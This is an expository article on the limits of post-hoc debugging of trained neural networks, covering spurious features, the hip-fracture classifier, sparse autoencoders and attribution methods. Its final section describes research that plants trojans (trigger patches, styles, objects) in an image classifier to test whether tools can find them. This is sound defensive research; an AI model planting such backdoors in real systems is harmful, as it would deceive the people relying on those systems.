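# Finding every feature a trained neural network depends on: the limits of debugging after training

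## Debugging a trained network, and two reasons it may be impossible to finish

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. An automatic procedure called training sets these numbers by working through examples, and the trained network can then sort photographs, read X-rays or continue a text. Its makers usually know how often it is right on examples they kept aside for testing, but they mostly do not know which patterns in the data its answers depend on. They would reject some of those patterns if they saw them.

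*Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models* (Adebayo, 2022) defines model debugging as detecting and fixing a model's mistakes. Most debugging is post-hoc, meaning that people look for faults in a trained network that wasn't designed to be readable. Whether this search can ever be complete is an open question, and there are two different arguments that it cannot be.

### Training

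Training starts from random parameter values. The network receives an example and produces an answer, and a separate algorithm then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the correct answer more likely. A large language model can have billions or trillions of parameters and goes through this loop trillions of times, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*. Developers design the loop but don't need to understand the mechanisms it produces, and in almost all cases they don't, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

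The training loop doesn't take into account why an answer is correct. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories, will therefore use any signal that raises accuracy if training rewards accuracy alone, including signals that look meaningless to a person. Such training doesn't favor a tail or a pair of ears over any other property that predicts "cat" equally well.

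Such properties of the input are called features (the next section defines them exactly). A spurious feature predicts the right answer in the training data but is not part of what the answer means. Adebayo gives the example of a collection of horse photographs taken entirely from one website that stamps its watermark on every picture. A network can do well on that collection by using the watermark to recognize horses, but it will fail on horse photographs from anywhere else.

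A network may not learn the real pattern even when the data contain it. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves this in a simple setting, a two-layer network trained with the standard algorithm on exclusive-or. In this task, the answer is "yes" if exactly one of two conditions holds, so neither condition is informative alone. The data also contain an easier pattern that correlates with the answer. During training, the easier pattern competes with the real one and eventually suppresses it.

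That is a toy model, but current systems show similar behaviour. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studied agents that learned when to call a search tool through reinforcement learning, which trains them with rewards. When a superficial cue in the prompt was paired with the search tool in at least 80% of the training examples that contained it, the agents later ran needless searches on mathematics problems with the same cue. At 70% and below, this behaviour largely disappeared. It is unknown whether that threshold holds for other cues and larger training runs.

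### The hip-fracture classifier

The example people in this field cite most readily comes from *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019). Badgeley, Zech and colleagues collected 23,602 hip radiographs from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, about 3% of which showed a fracture. They took a network already trained on everyday photographs, retrained its final layer to detect fractures, and tested it on patients whose images were not used in training.

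Raw accuracy means little when fractures are so rare, since answering "no fracture" every time would be right on more than 96% of the test images. The researchers therefore relied mainly on AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen fracture image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without a fracture. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The classifier reached 0.78, a moderate result that doesn't look suspicious.

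Models trained on the same images could identify which scanner had taken the picture (AUC 1.00) and, less accurately, whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79). Hospital records alone, such as the scanner, the department and the priority of the order, predicted fractures better than the images did (0.89 against 0.78). A likely reason is that triage sends patients with a suspected fracture along a different route through the hospital, and that route leaves traces in the picture.

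The ordinary test could not reveal that a classifier relied on those traces, because the test images came from the same hospitals and years as the training images. The scanner used was correlated with fractures in both sets, so even a much higher test score would not have exposed the fault.

To find it, the researchers rebuilt the test set by pairing each fracture image with one non-fracture image. They chose the non-fracture images first at random, then from patients whose records were increasingly similar to those of the fracture patients. The accuracy figures below are from the study's preprint, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018).

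| Non-fracture images in the test set | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.78 | 74% |
| One per fracture, at random | 0.77 | 76% |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 | 72% |
| Matched on all patient variables, including pain and recent falls | 0.67 | 65% |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 | 56% |

On the last test set, where the surrounding circumstances no longer helped predict the answer, the classifier's AUC is indistinguishable from guessing. The classifier had relied almost entirely on those circumstances. Matching on age and sex alone, as some earlier studies did, would not have revealed this.

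*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) summarises the case as a model that relied on the type of scanner. But the experiment shows reliance on patient and hospital variables taken together, and it does not isolate the scanner. The model was also lightly trained, on 572 fracture images shrunk to 299 pixels on a side, with most of the network fixed in advance. The shortcut is not inevitable, however. Badgeley and colleagues ran the same kind of test on another group's hip-fracture classifier, which was trained on many more fractures and used a close-up of the joint. It scored 0.99 both before and after matching, although there were fewer recorded variables to match on.

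Relying on such clues isn't always harmful. Badgeley and colleagues point out that a fully automatic system might as well use them. The reliance causes harm when a radiologist combines the classifier's score with what the patient's file already shows, and so unknowingly counts the same evidence twice.

How the researchers found the fault matters most for the question of whether a search can be complete. Without looking inside the network, they checked the classifier against a list of about twenty variables, each of which a hospital had recorded and a person could name.

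### Why a network is harder to debug than a program

When ordinary software produces a wrong output, a programmer can trace it to a line of code and compare what that line does with a specification, the document that sets out what the program is for. A trained network has no such line of code and no specification.

A trained network has neurons instead of lines of code. A neuron is a small unit that takes in numbers from the units before it, weights them by the network's parameters, adds them up and passes on a result. The result for a given input is the neuron's activation. Anyone with access to the network can read every parameter and activation, which Quanta Magazine compares to having a perfect map of a brain with an electrode on each cell. These numbers do not explain what the network is doing, partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so one cannot assign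 each neuron a single meaning.

A fault can also be spread across a network, leaving no single faulty part to remove. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared image networks trained on skewed data with networks trained on clean data, layer by layer, and found damage throughout the network. The early layers contributed mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and the late layers by losing the features the network should have used.

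The subtler problem is that no specification lists which features a network may base its answers on. Adebayo defines a model bug as a case where the model's answer *f(x)* for an input *x* differs from the true answer *y* by at least some tolerance *τ* that the user has chosen. If a house is worth $100,000 and the tolerance is $10,000, a prediction of $50,000 is a bug. This definition covers wrong answers, but under it the hip-fracture classifier has no bug on any radiograph where relying on the scanner happens to give the right answer, even though the basis for that answer is wrong. Adebayo leaves it to experts in the subject to judge which features are acceptable, and they can only judge a feature that someone has shown them.

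### Inspecting afterwards, or building to be read

Post-hoc inspection commonly relies on two kinds of tool. The older kind is the attribution map, which marks the parts of an input that mattered for the output. Some methods compute how much the output would shift if each pixel or word changed slightly; others cover up or replace parts of the input and measure how the output changes. In a well-known demonstration that Adebayo and colleagues recount, researchers used the LIME method to show that an image classifier was identifying wolves by the snow in the background. The map only marks a location, so a person has to work out which feature there the network is using. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) observes that such a map can reveal that a network is sensitive to a region without explaining the mechanism responsible.

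The newer kind is the sparse autoencoder, which addresses the problem of neurons with several meanings. Networks can represent more features than a layer has dimensions by letting the features overlap, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys this phenomenon. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to separate the overlapping features by rewriting the first network's activations as a sum of a few items from a very long list. Researchers then work out what each item stands for from the inputs that activate it. In 2024 Anthropic reported tens of millions of such items in its language model Claude 3 Sonnet.

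Both tools only approximate the network's own computation, a weakness that *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes to post-hoc methods in general. The alternative is to build a model whose workings people can read from the start. Small decision trees and simple weighted sums have always been readable in this way, and some researchers are now trying to make large models readable too. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained Steerling-8B, a language model whose output splits exactly into contributions from labelled concepts plus a remainder.

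They argue that post-hoc tools fail for a common reason: ordinary training rewards prediction and doesn't require parts that a person could name, so people use the tools to search for a structure that nobody put there. The argument is worth considering, though it comes from Guide Labs, which builds models designed to have such parts, and Adebayo is one of its authors. Even they do not claim that people can fully understand Steerling-8B.

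### The scale argument and the comprehension argument

The hip-fracture check worked because there were only a few candidate features and each one had a name. The two arguments are that a network may depend on too many features to check, and that some of those features may have no name.

The scale argument is that a large network depends on too many features for anyone to find them all, check which ones it really uses, and work out how they interact. A search could find many faults without showing that none remain. Adebayo calls the range of possible spurious signals "vast", and *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that complete coverage of a leading model might take billions or trillions of features.

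The comprehension argument is that some of the features networks use may correspond to nothing a person can perceive or put into words. Nobody will understand an explanation that includes these features, but leaving them out will make the explanation wrong about what the network uses. Ilyas and colleagues gave an early version of this argument in 2019, when they concluded that researchers must consider how a model is trained if they want explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

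The two arguments are independent. If a network had a trillion features, each as plain as "contains a watermark", every feature would be easy to explain, but the search for them might still never end. If a network had only twelve features, and one was a texture too faint for people to see, someone could list all twelve in an afternoon and still be unable to tell whether the texture was a legitimate sign of a fracture or a trace of the scanner. Faster computers and automated search might help with the number of features, but they would not by themselves explain what the texture means.

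## What a feature is, and what it means for a network to depend on one

Researchers use the word "feature" for three different things, which do not always coincide. So a person who lists twelve features of a network cannot safely assume that it has exactly twelve, or that another careful person would find the same ones.

### Three meanings of the word

A feature can be a function of the input, a rule that takes a photograph and returns a value. For example, "has a watermark" returns 1 for some photographs and 0 for the rest. Debugging is about features in this sense, because the worry is that the network's answer depends on the wrong property of the input. If "has a watermark" and "shows grass" are features, then so is "has a watermark and shows grass", and one can keep combining features forever. So there is no definite list of all the features until someone fixes a vocabulary for describing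 them.

A feature can also be a direction in activation space, and part of the appeal of this meaning is that it promises a definite list. The activations of a layer with *d* neurons are *d* numbers, which one can treat as a point in a *d*-dimensional space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in that space, and each point is a sum of the directions of the features present:

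*h(x) = z₁(x)·a₁ + z₂(x)·a₂ + … + z_M(x)·a_M*

Here *h(x)* stands for the activations on input *x*, *aᵢ* for the direction of feature *i*, and *zᵢ(x)* for how strongly that feature is present. For any one input, most of the *z*'s are zero. If the hypothesis holds, the list of features is finite and *M* is a definite number.

Lastly, a feature can be a concept a person could name, such as "jazz" or "legal language". Most published examples are of this kind because unnamed features make poor examples.

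The meanings come apart even in simple cases. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, keep the functions *z* separate from the directions *a*, and their mathematics shows why. Suppose that every text about jazz is also about music. Then for any number *λ* of zero or more,

*z_music·a_music + z_jazz·a_jazz = (z_music + λ·z_jazz)·a_music + z_jazz·(a_jazz − λ·a_music)*

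Both sides describe the same activations, and the "jazz" term is active for exactly the same texts on both. But the direction that goes with jazz is different for every *λ*, so the direction is a matter of choice even though the concept and the set of texts are definite.

A direction can also have no corresponding concept. For example, a network that repeats some internal step might keep a running count of the repetitions. The count would serve a clear function in the network, but someone looking only at the inputs that make it large would struggle to say what those inputs have in common.

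### Dependence

A network depends on a feature if changing that feature, with the rest held fixed, changes its output. Write *x* for an input, *x′* for the same input with one feature altered, and *f* for the network. The effect of the change on that input is

*Δ(x) = f(x′) − f(x)*

and the average size of *Δ* over many inputs measures how much the network depends on the feature. When the right answer *y* is available, one can measure the damage instead, using a loss *L* that grows as answers get worse:

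*average of L(f(x′), y) − L(f(x), y)*

The same definition applies inside the network. An experimenter can remove one direction from the activations (ablation) or add more of it (steering), then run the remaining layers.

Someone still has to choose which output to measure. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) asked a language model for the first letter of a word. They subtracted the model's average score for the other 25 letters from its raw score for the correct one, and measured an ablation's effect as the change in that difference.

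A network's output can correlate with a feature the network does not depend on. A hip-fracture classifier that looked only at bone would still give higher scores, on average, to images from whichever scanner imaged more fractures. The matched test sets in the hip-fracture study removed the correlation between scanner and fracture but did not alter any image, so they could not isolate the scanner's effect.

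A network may also encode a property in its activations without depending on it. Researchers often look for a property with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the property from a layer's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but as Chanin and colleagues note, later layers may not use it.

The phrase "with the rest held fixed" is the difficult part of the definition. Removing a scanner's traces from a radiograph requires deciding what the image would have looked like without them, and two reasonable people could decide differently.

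### Two cues that hide each other

A very small classifier shows how much the choice of intervention matters. It takes two cues, *A* and *B*, each +1 or −1, and answers with the sign of 0.6*A* + 0.4*B*. In the training data, both cues always match the right answer. The table gives the results of altering the cues in a case where both are +1. The case where both are −1 is its mirror image. The last column is the logistic loss, a standard measure that penalises weak scores as well as wrong answers.

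| Change | Score | Predictions that change | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | – | 0.31 |
| Set *A* to zero | 0.4 | None | 0.51 |
| Set *B* to zero | 0.6 | None | 0.44 |
| Reverse *A* | −0.2 | All | 0.80 |
| Reverse *B* | 0.2 | None | 0.60 |
| Set both to zero | 0 | No answer either way | 0.69 |

An auditor who deletes one cue at a time and counts changed answers will conclude that the classifier depends on neither, because the remaining cue is enough to produce the same answer. Yet the classifier uses no other information. An auditor who reverses the cues will conclude that it depends on *A* alone. That is correct as long as both cues are always present, since *A* determines the answer whenever they disagree, but *B* determines the answer whenever *A* is missing. Measuring the loss instead of counting changed answers would have revealed both dependences.

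This can mislead a developer who is trying to repair a classifier. Suppose that *A* is a watermark and *B* is a border that the same website adds to its pictures. A developer who crops out the watermark and sees that accuracy holds steady might conclude that the classifier relied on the horse all along, when it could be relying on the border.

Inspecting the activations on the training data does not help much here. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a method that only reconstructs activations cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together, unless it makes further assumptions. Peng and colleagues make the same point about their own theory. A sparse autoencoder trained only on pictures with both the watermark and the border could represent the two as one item, and a person who labelled that item "watermark" would miss the border.

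### Why two searches return different lists

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) return different lists even without the extreme case of features that always occur together. Researchers call each item on an SAE's list a latent. A latent has a direction and, for each input, an activation, which is usually zero. Researchers mostly compare latents by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles.

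In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) define an ideal list of units, which they call canonical, as one that is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. They trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an old language model, and compared them.

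The known problem was feature splitting, in which one latent in a small SAE is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger SAE. Leask and colleagues recount a case in which a latent for base64 (a way of writing computer data as text) split into three, for letters, digits and encoded plain text. Splitting alone might be harmless if larger SAEs only added detail. To test this, they inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured how well the combination reconstructed the activations. A latent that lowered the error carried information the smaller SAE had missed, while one that raised it duplicated information already there.

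They found both kinds. In their second-smallest SAE, 657 of the 1,536 latents, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match among the 768 latents in the smallest, so the smaller lists were incomplete.

The larger lists had a different defect, in that one latent could stand for a combination of simpler features. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, an SAE with six latents can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". An SAE with nine can have one latent for each combination, such as "blue square". Training rewards SAEs for using few latents at a time, so it favours the nine combinations. Leask and colleagues, who credit the example to Lewis Smith, looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the directions of a first one with 49,152 latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany,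 astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. When they gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the right latent out of five, it succeeded 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the directions, so these breakdowns are far from exact.

Feature absorption is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use a latent as a detector. Chanin and colleagues studied an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B in which a latent for words starting with S responded to most of them but not to "short". A separate latent for "short" had absorbed the information about the first letter, and ablating that latent sharply reduced the model's preference for S. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, ablating it no longer had a large effect.

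They reproduced the effect with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them perfectly. When one feature occurred only together with another, the latent for the broader feature did not activate whenever the narrower one was present. This again happens because training rewards the SAE for using few latents, and activating "short" alone uses fewer than activating both "short" and "starts with S". They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had published. A latent that looks like a detector for deception could have similar gaps, and the examples that activate it most strongly would not reveal them.

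Even two SAEs of the same size can learn different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting values. On a small model, Pythia 160M, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. But an older type of SAE gave more consistent results, and earlier studies of smaller SAEs had found overlaps above 90%.

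Peng and colleagues argue that a definite list still exists. They prove that if activations are sums of a few directions each, and if the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, then the list of directions is unique in the sense that no other list can describe every input with fewer features at a time, and any shorter list must sometimes use at least twice as many. They also show that an SAE too small for the whole list should learn the most common features first, so larger SAEs should keep those features and add rarer ones.

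They tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger one. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across SAEs trained on different collections of text, compared with at most 15% for an older statistical method. They also found broad features that vanished from medium-sized SAEs and came back in the largest. This stopped happening when they let the smaller SAEs use more latents at a time, which suggests that some splitting occurs because researchers set that limit too low.

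This is the best evidence so far that SAE lists are not arbitrary, but it comes from two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for search and comparison and do not generate text. It can also be reconciled with the work on random starting values. Paulo and Belrose found that smaller SAEs agree more, and that the latents common to all nine SAEs included the most frequently active ones. Both results may reflect common features being stable and rare ones not. That would be a problem for debugging, because a spurious feature that appears in one input in a million would be among the last to become stable.

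### Whether the listed features are real

A list can be stable and still be wrong, so several researchers have tried to test the latents themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) showed that an SAE can reproduce activations fairly well without recovering most of the true features. They began with artificial activations whose true features they had chosen: 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. They trained four types of SAE, giving each the correct list length and the correct number of active latents. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most common.

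Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check an SAE against, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with handicapped ones, in which they fixed one component at random values or kept it close to them. If the usual scores measure whether an SAE has found real features, the handicapped SAEs should score much worse. The table gives the results for one type of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Probing measures how well a single latent predicts a concept such as positive sentiment. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without disturbing others.

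| SAE | Variation reproduced | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random starting values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The headline claim is that the handicapped SAEs match trained ones, but no single handicapped version does so on every test. The best probing score and the best editing score come from different versions. Across all the models and SAE types tested, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The strongest competitor is also less random than it sounds, because its directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. Under that limit, a direction can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with one that training picks out. The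 results still support the researchers' own narrower conclusion that good scores on these tests do not guarantee that an SAE has found the right features.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) borrowed a statistical method from fields such as genomics, where testing thousands of candidates guarantees some false hits. The method builds a fake partner, or knockoff, for each latent. The knockoffs have the same pattern of correlations as the real latents but no connection of their own to the label being predicted. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active latents from an SAE for the small model Pythia-70M and used 4,096 sentences from movie reviews. He fitted one classifier to the latents and their knockoffs together to predict whether a review was positive. A latent passed if the classifier gave it clearly more weight than its knockoff, with the threshold set so that no more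 than about 10% of the latents that passed should be false hits.

Of the 512 latents, 129 passed, and Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The test cannot support that conclusion, because it measures only whether a latent helps predict the label of a movie review, and a genuine latent for French text or for commas would fail. Two latents that carry the same information can also mask each other, much as the two cues did. And since nobody altered the network's activations, even the 129 might be features that the network never uses.

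Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, intervened in a toy network that compresses 32 artificial features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained a good SAE and a deliberately poor one, matched each of the 22 features to the latent with the closest direction, and presented each feature on its own. In the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents never became active when their feature was present. The same was true of 2 of the 22 in the good SAE, although each had a cosine similarity above 0.9999 with its feature.

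The figure of 17, or 77%, should be treated with caution. In the summary, Bal describes these latents as having passed the usual similarity threshold of 0.90, but in the detailed results Bal names only one of the 17 that did. In a more controlled re-run, 18 features in the poor SAE passed the threshold and 3 of their latents were silent, while in the good SAE 2 out of 22 were again silent. On GPT-2 Small, Bal found matches for only 7 of 83 hand-written concepts, even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, and 1 of those 7 latents was silent. These numbers are too small to estimate the rate of silent latents in real models.

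The two silent latents in the good SAE are more informative than the percentages. In each case the toy network had stored two features along one line, pointing in opposite directions. The SAE used a single latent for the line, and because a latent's activation cannot be negative, it responded to only one of the features. Ablating it did nothing to the second feature. But when Bal pushed the activations along the same line in the negative direction, the second feature's output rose by 203 times the average movement of the others in one case and 310 times in the other. As with the two cues, the conclusion depends on the intervention, since ablation suggests the latent has no connection with the second feature, while steering with the latent controls that feature precisely.

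### Features of the activations, or of the computation

More generally, a latent may not correspond to anything the network uses because a standard SAE is trained only to reproduce a layer's activations with few latents. Its training does not take into account what the later layers do. It therefore favors giving a latent to a direction that varies a lot, even if every later layer ignores it, and may leave out a faint direction that determines the model's answer. On this argument, SAEs find the features of the activations, which partly reflect the statistics of the text, rather than the features of the model's computation. Korznikov and colleagues cite a study in which SAEs found features even in language models with random, untrained weights, which had no learned computation.

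Ablation and steering partly answer this objection because they can confirm that a particular latent matters, as the experiment with "short" did. But they cannot show that the latents together cover everything the network does. That conclusion requires a further assumption, the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that a network's whole computation consists of operations on directions, each with one meaning a person could understand. If this is true, a long enough catalogue of these directions would fully describe the network. Leask and colleagues cite Lewis Smith's argument that the hypothesis could be wrong. Plenty of evidence supports the weaker claim that networks represent many things as directions, which is not in dispute here.

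One objection is that the world does not divide into simple concepts that a catalogue could list. "Dog" might be one concept or a bundle of breeds, and an SAE with enough latents could assign one to every example it had seen, which would reproduce the network's activations without explaining them. Another objection is that some directions, like the running count, may only make sense as part of a procedure, so no description in terms of inputs would capture them.

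The deepest objection is that a system can have knowledge that it doesn't represent anywhere. A chess program may choose a move because a search through thousands of continuations scored it slightly higher than the alternatives. The program stores its decision in a place one can find, but it doesn't store the reason anywhere, because the reason is the whole search. Some knowledge has to work this way. If following a rule always required consulting a stored copy of it, consulting the copy would require another rule, and so on without end. A network might likewise pursue a goal through many habits that add up to it, without any direction that represents the goal, and a catalogue of features would then have no entry for it.

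Nobody has shown that language models contain a search like the chess program's, and defenders can usually keep the hypothesis by loosening the definition of a feature. But a looser definition also weakens the promise of a complete catalogue.

This objection does not apply to dependence on properties of the input. An experimenter can add a watermark to a photograph and see whether the network's answer changes, however the network stores the information, but must first think to test for watermarks.

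Defenders of SAEs usually reply that a list can be useful without being unique. Paulo and Belrose call their lists a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and Leask and colleagues advise trying several sizes and keeping whichever suits the task. This seems right for finding faults. If one SAE has a latent for the watermark and another does not, the first has still led someone to a real fault, which an intervention can confirm. The argument is less helpful to someone who wants to report that no faults remain, because another SAE might reveal a fault that the first one missed.

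## Looking for a suspected fault and for an unsuspected one

Debugging can mean testing for a suspected fault, such as a horse classifier's reliance on a watermark, or looking for faults that nobody has suspected. Only the second task bears on whether anyone can find every fault, because finding them all requires thinking of each fault worth testing for, as well as testing for it. In the hip-fracture study, Badgeley and colleagues mostly did the first, since they tested variables that a hospital had already recorded.

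Nobody has a full list of a real network's faults, so researchers test how well a search works by planting features for it to find. They alter the training data so that a network learns to depend on a feature they chose, confirm that it did, and then see whether people or programs can find it. The researchers can vary what the searchers know about the fault, which inputs they have, and whether they can read the network's weights.

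### Skies, hospital tags and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), pasted every bird in a training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network told sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals, so it had learned the backgrounds. The researchers then compared the maps produced by 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that put all the weight on the background. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical and unrelated maps score near 0, 13 of the methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1. A looser comparison gave 0.78 to 0.98, but its ideal map was weighted by the same method's map of the background alone, so a method could score well by producing similar maps with and without the animal.

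Most of the maps therefore showed the fault. To see whether people would act on them, the researchers asked 54 participants to play quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw pictures of dogs with the network's predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. With the three kinds of map tested, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, yet some still recommended the model. Participants rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong, a clue that is missing when a network gives the right answer for the wrong reason.

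Two years later, Adebayo and colleagues separated known from unknown faults directly. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and attached one of three signals to a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. For a signal attached to class *c*, they measured dependence with a spurious score,

*P( f(x with the signal added) = c, given that f(x) ≠ c )*

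which is the chance that adding the signal moves an image into class *c* when the network had put it elsewhere. They called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at images that contained it, the attribution maps for the hand X-rays had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to the ideal map. But maps from normal networks, which ignored the tag, still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61. An engineer looking for the tag might therefore have seen it in maps from either kind of network. All the methods did poorly on the blur.

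To imitate an engineer who doesn't know about the tag, the researchers compared maps from spurious and normal networks on images without it. They conclude that the maps give no warning, but their figures are less clear-cut. For three of the four methods, the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on their own scale, so the maps did differ. However, an engineer has no normal network to compare with, and can't tell from an odd-looking map what is causing it.

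Concept methods are more obviously limited, because they test only for concepts that someone has thought to supply. TCAV, the one the researchers tested, needs a set of example pictures for each concept and measures how strongly the output responds to that concept. It detected the tag and the stripes when given examples of them, but missed the blur even when given examples of it. When the researchers supplied only ordinary medical concepts, the scores for spurious and normal networks did not differ detectably.

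They also ran a study with 200 participants and told about half of them that the model might rely on spurious signals. The table gives the median recommendation for a spurious model, on the same 1-to-5 scale.

| Explanation shown | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people more cautious, but only participants who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the model. Some of the caution was indiscriminate, since people who saw influential training images gave a sound model a 3 as well.

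### Information in the maps that people do not see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) dispute this pessimistic reading in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They replaced the human reader with a classifier. For each of three artifacts (a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole picture), they used simple computer-generated shapes to train 100 networks that relied on the artifact and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then tested whether it could tell from a single explanation if a new network relied on the artifact. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

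| Type of explanation | Accuracy on dSprites (flat shapes) | Accuracy on 3dshapes (rendered scenes) |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training examples | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concept extraction | 71–74% | 57–72% |

On 3dshapes, attribution maps revealed the fault at least 98% of the time, even for images that neither contained the artifact nor belonged to the class it predicted. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that would alert a person, but they did not run a user study.

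Concept methods did worst here, but in the 2022 study concept scores were the only explanation that led people to reject a model. The two results are compatible if people can read the little information that concept scores carry but not the much larger amount in attribution maps.

However, this does not show that anyone can find an unsuspected fault, because each classifier had learned from 70 networks with the same artifact it was later tested on. A more relevant experiment would train the classifier on networks that rely on squares or stripes and test it on networks that rely on something else.

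### What a fixed dataset leaves out

An attribution map explains a network's output for one input, so it can only highlight something in that input. The same limit applies to any method that runs on a fixed dataset. Suppose a dataset contains no forks, and networks *f* and *g* give the same outputs on every image in it, but *g* outputs "cicada" for any picture that contains a fork. Every method that uses only those outputs will return the same report for both networks. Adding images from the same source won't help if they don't contain forks either.

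Reading the weights or activations may avoid this problem, because a dependence can leave traces even when the input lacks the feature, as it did on 3dshapes, but such traces aren't guaranteed. A sparse autoencoder has the same weakness, since it isn't trained to reconstruct a feature that never occurs in its training text.

Casper, Li and colleagues, in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), argue that this is part of the reason interpretability tools had found so few previously unknown bugs. They planted 12 trojans, which are associations between a trigger and a wrong answer, in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face, pasted into the picture. Four were styles, such as the texture of elephant skin, applied to the whole picture. Four were real objects, such as a fork, that were already in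 the photograph.

They first gave 16 attribution methods an unrealistic advantage by running them on images that contained the patches. Most struggled to outperform an edge detector, which just marks outlines, at locating the patches.

They then tried feature synthesis, which needs no images of the trigger. A program starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the network's score for a chosen class, in the hope that the result will resemble whatever triggers that class. They tested seven existing methods and two of their own. For each trojan, 100 people per method looked at the synthesized images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table averages their published results for some of the methods by type of trigger.

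| Method | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR, built to detect trojans | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Visualizing the target class (best version) | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Robust feature-level adversaries | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| SNAFUE (new), which searches natural images | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Images from all nine methods together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

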